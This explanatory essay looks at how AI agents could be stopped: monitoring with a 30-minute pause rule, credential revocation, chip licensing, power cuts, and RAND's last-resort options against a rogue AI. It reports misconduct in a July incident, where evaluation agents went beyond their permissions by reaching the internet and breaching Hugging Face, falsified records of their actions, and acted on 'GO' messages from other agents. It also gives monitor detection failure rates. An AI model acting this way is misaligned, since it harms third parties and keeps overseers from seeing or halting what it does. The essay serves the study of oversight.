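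OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July the agents' traffic crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It could have ended the tests at any of these points, but nobody with the authority to do so understood how serious the problem was.

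Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Their inquiry also covered nothing after 13 July, so the account of the later shutdown comes only from OpenAI. That account is fairly credible because it makes the company look slow.

### Thirty minutes to decide

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses these systems as the model for what policymakers would like for AI. OpenAI is building something similar, but it depends on people for now.

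OpenAI uses AI models to monitor its agents' written reasoning and actions. A severe alert pages staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to halt every run of a particular agent or test, and to end a test if nobody answers the page. It eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

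OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because OpenAI already had such monitors in July but did not run them on this test. But it has since used the incident to improve its monitoring, so detecting that same incident is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a new kind of attack.

The monitor also has to detect the problem before the 30 minutes can start. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives Anthropic's figures for a monitor described in the company's report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic tested the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time and caught the other 12 only sometimes, which means it caught between 23 and 47 percent of the attacks in an average trial. Newer monitors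 may do better, but a shutdown that depended on this one would have failed to start more than half the time.

Agents may also interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained false records of an agent's actions. These were small experiments that were easy to spot, but they are a good reason not to let a stop depend only on records the agent can change.

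Thirty minutes is a short time in a hacking campaign that lasts several days, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 27 km in that time, and the battery of a Bumblebee interceptor would already be empty. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to notify staff in the first place. An agent that controls aircraft would need an automatic stop, and the California trials showed that the stop would have to land the drone as well as end the program.

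Anthropic took the simpler precaution of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. On 9 October 2026 it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. This precaution doesn't depend on detection, but it fails if the isolation fails, as OpenAI's did. Cutting off internet access would also be impractical for many agents that do useful work. An agent in a data centre needs some connection to fly a drone, although it could use a private line that reaches nothing else.

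Both companies' measures apply to computers they control. A company can also refuse service to a customer who misuses its model, but it cannot shut down a model that somebody has downloaded and runs on their own machines. Hugging Face used such a model to analyse the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An attacker could run the same model, and its maker could not shut it down.

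### Credentials, chips and electricity

An operator can also stop an agent by cutting off its access to other services. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has developed a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets a customer halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It blocks the agent's credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, though Axios cites no outside test.

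Revoking an agent's credentials can work wherever the agent is running, because other services then refuse it access. But each service has to check the credentials, and somebody has to know which ones the agent holds. In July the agents held Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI could not cancel. After Hugging Face revoked them, some of the remaining agents noticed that they had lost access. One attributed an error to an overloaded server and waited for the server to recover.

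Drone operators could similarly withdraw an agent's credentials. If a program like DroneServer stopped accepting the agent's key, the agent could send no more commands through it, but the operator would still have to order the aircraft to land. Withdrawing credentials would not help against someone misusing their own drone and ground station, because that person would issue the keys.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Refusing a chip's licence would stop every model running on it, whoever owned the chip, so in principle this could stop agents even in a private data centre whose owner was misusing them. Versions of the technology already exist, but the center says they need much better protection against people who try to get round them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism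 into all the most advanced ones.

Even if they agreed, the new rule would not affect older chips that lack the mechanism, and it might not cover the cheaper chips that a small drone can carry. How quickly an agent stopped would depend on how the licences worked. If they lasted 30 days and the issuer could only refuse to renew them, an agent would keep running for 15 more days on average. The issuer would also have a power much like SpaceX's control of the Starlink whitelist, and could use it against legitimate customers.

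US officials could not cut a data centre's electricity both quickly and lawfully, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026). If the company refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Officials would also have to find the right building. Even then, cutting it off from the grid might not shut it down, because in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

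Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In that situation the owner can usually stop the system faster, as OpenAI could have in July. The legal delay matters most if the owner refuses, and the difficulty of finding the hardware matters most if the agent has moved to someone else's computers.

### Nuclear pulses against an AI that has spread worldwide

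In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the government's survival. He chose three last resorts that the country might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so his doubts about the global options are not evidence against local ones.

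The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces voltages in wires and antennas below. The first part of the pulse is very brief and can reach 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, an antenna one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it, and longer wires would pick up more. A slower part of the pulse could also cripple the electricity grid.

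A windowless building with metal siding provides 20 dB of shielding against the pulse, which reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, so the 500 volts would fall to about 50. Vermeer suspects that large data centres, which would be the main targets, may be especially well protected. Drones stored in a metal building would have similar protection.

The strongest part of the pulse would also cover a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75 percent of the peak strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. The atmosphere would need time to recover between them, and nobody knows how long. Meanwhile, an AI that still had a working network could copy itself to places the pulses had not reached.

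The only way to find out how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse. The harm to people is easier to predict. They would lose power, communications and the computers they needed to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the pulse might leave it in a stronger position. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and his reasons are convincing even if his estimates of area are far off.

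### A global internet shutdown

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to keep the AI from copying itself to new computers and from coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt one.

Internet routing relies on each large network announcing to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If the companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their announcements, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. To force this, the US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based outside the US. Automatic monitoring might restore the announcements, and a capable AI might set up new routes through computers it controlled.

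The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would be an easier target. Its 13 main directories, called root servers, are run by twelve organisations, nine based in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, other computers keep temporary copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably still work for about a day after a shutdown. An AI might not need the directory because it could use the numerical addresses directly, so a shutdown could affect people more than the AI.

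The third way is to disconnect the cables. More than 1,000 exchange points join the world's networks, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling 10 to 20 of the busiest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, though private connections and satellites would still carry some. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between governments, so he considers it impossible in the time available.

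A successful internet shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run factories and power stations. It would do far more damage than Russia's mobile internet shutdowns. The AI would also remain on every computer it had already reached, and people would have to remove it without the internet to coordinate.

The shutdown would stop AI agents from flying only the drones they control from a distant data centre. A drone with a model on board would remain under its agent's control, and if a person was connected to it over the internet, the shutdown could even remove the only way to recall it.

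### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. The first type, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power so that the rogue AI had less. It would need to break into new systems and adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove it. It should also have an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use it first.

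The second type, a hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need enough freedom to beat a capable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects the two may be incompatible. However, its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal processing power from scattered devices.

That advantage disappears if the rogue AI starts in a well-equipped data centre. The agents in July ran on OpenAI's own research computers, at least until the company shut them down. Vermeer's argument applies better to an AI that has already lost access to such computers.

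The July incident gives some evidence for and against using AI in this way. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and analyse it much faster than people could alone. But the AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used in their inquiry sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no specific case of lying, but they could not rule it out. During the attack, one agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent sent it a "GO" message. A hunter/killer AI would come across messages from the agents it was supposed to remove, so it would have to resist that kind of persuasion.

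Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls it highly speculative. It would also do less direct damage, unless it became a second rogue AI.

He suggests using the options in layers, starting with specialised AI, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. But these measures could interfere with one another. Shutting down the internet would stop the hunter/killer AI from reaching new computers, and a pulse could destroy the data centres it ran on. Governments would have to decide how long to let the hunter/killer AI work before shutting down the internet.

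### Deciding whom and when to stop

All of these measures require somebody to decide that the situation is serious enough to use them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found that neither companies nor governments had agreed on when an incident should trigger an emergency response or which warning signs mattered most. The staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June faced much the same problem a year later.

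Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone notices. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and nobody can fully monitor what people do with a model they have downloaded. Somani and colleagues recommend that companies write clear rules for raising the alarm and practise them regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step in this direction, but it applies only to OpenAI's own computers.

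RAND also tested how a government might respond, in an exercise it ran four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played senior US national security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who was behind the attack before they could choose a response, and they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. For example, a government that blames China may threaten retaliation, but if a rogue agent is using Chinese computers, the government needs China's help to shut them down.

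Many participants thought it might be almost impossible to stop rogue agents that had spread so widely. The scenario partly led them to this view, because the agents had already spread before the discussion began. The participants' priorities are more useful: faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could better withstand an attack, and a detailed plan prepared before a crisis.

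Identifying the attacker was also slow in July. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies worked out that the agents were OpenAI's on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and both companies had come across the same outside account. This took four days from the disclosure even though OpenAI was willing to help, whereas someone deliberately misusing agents would have had good reason to stay silent.
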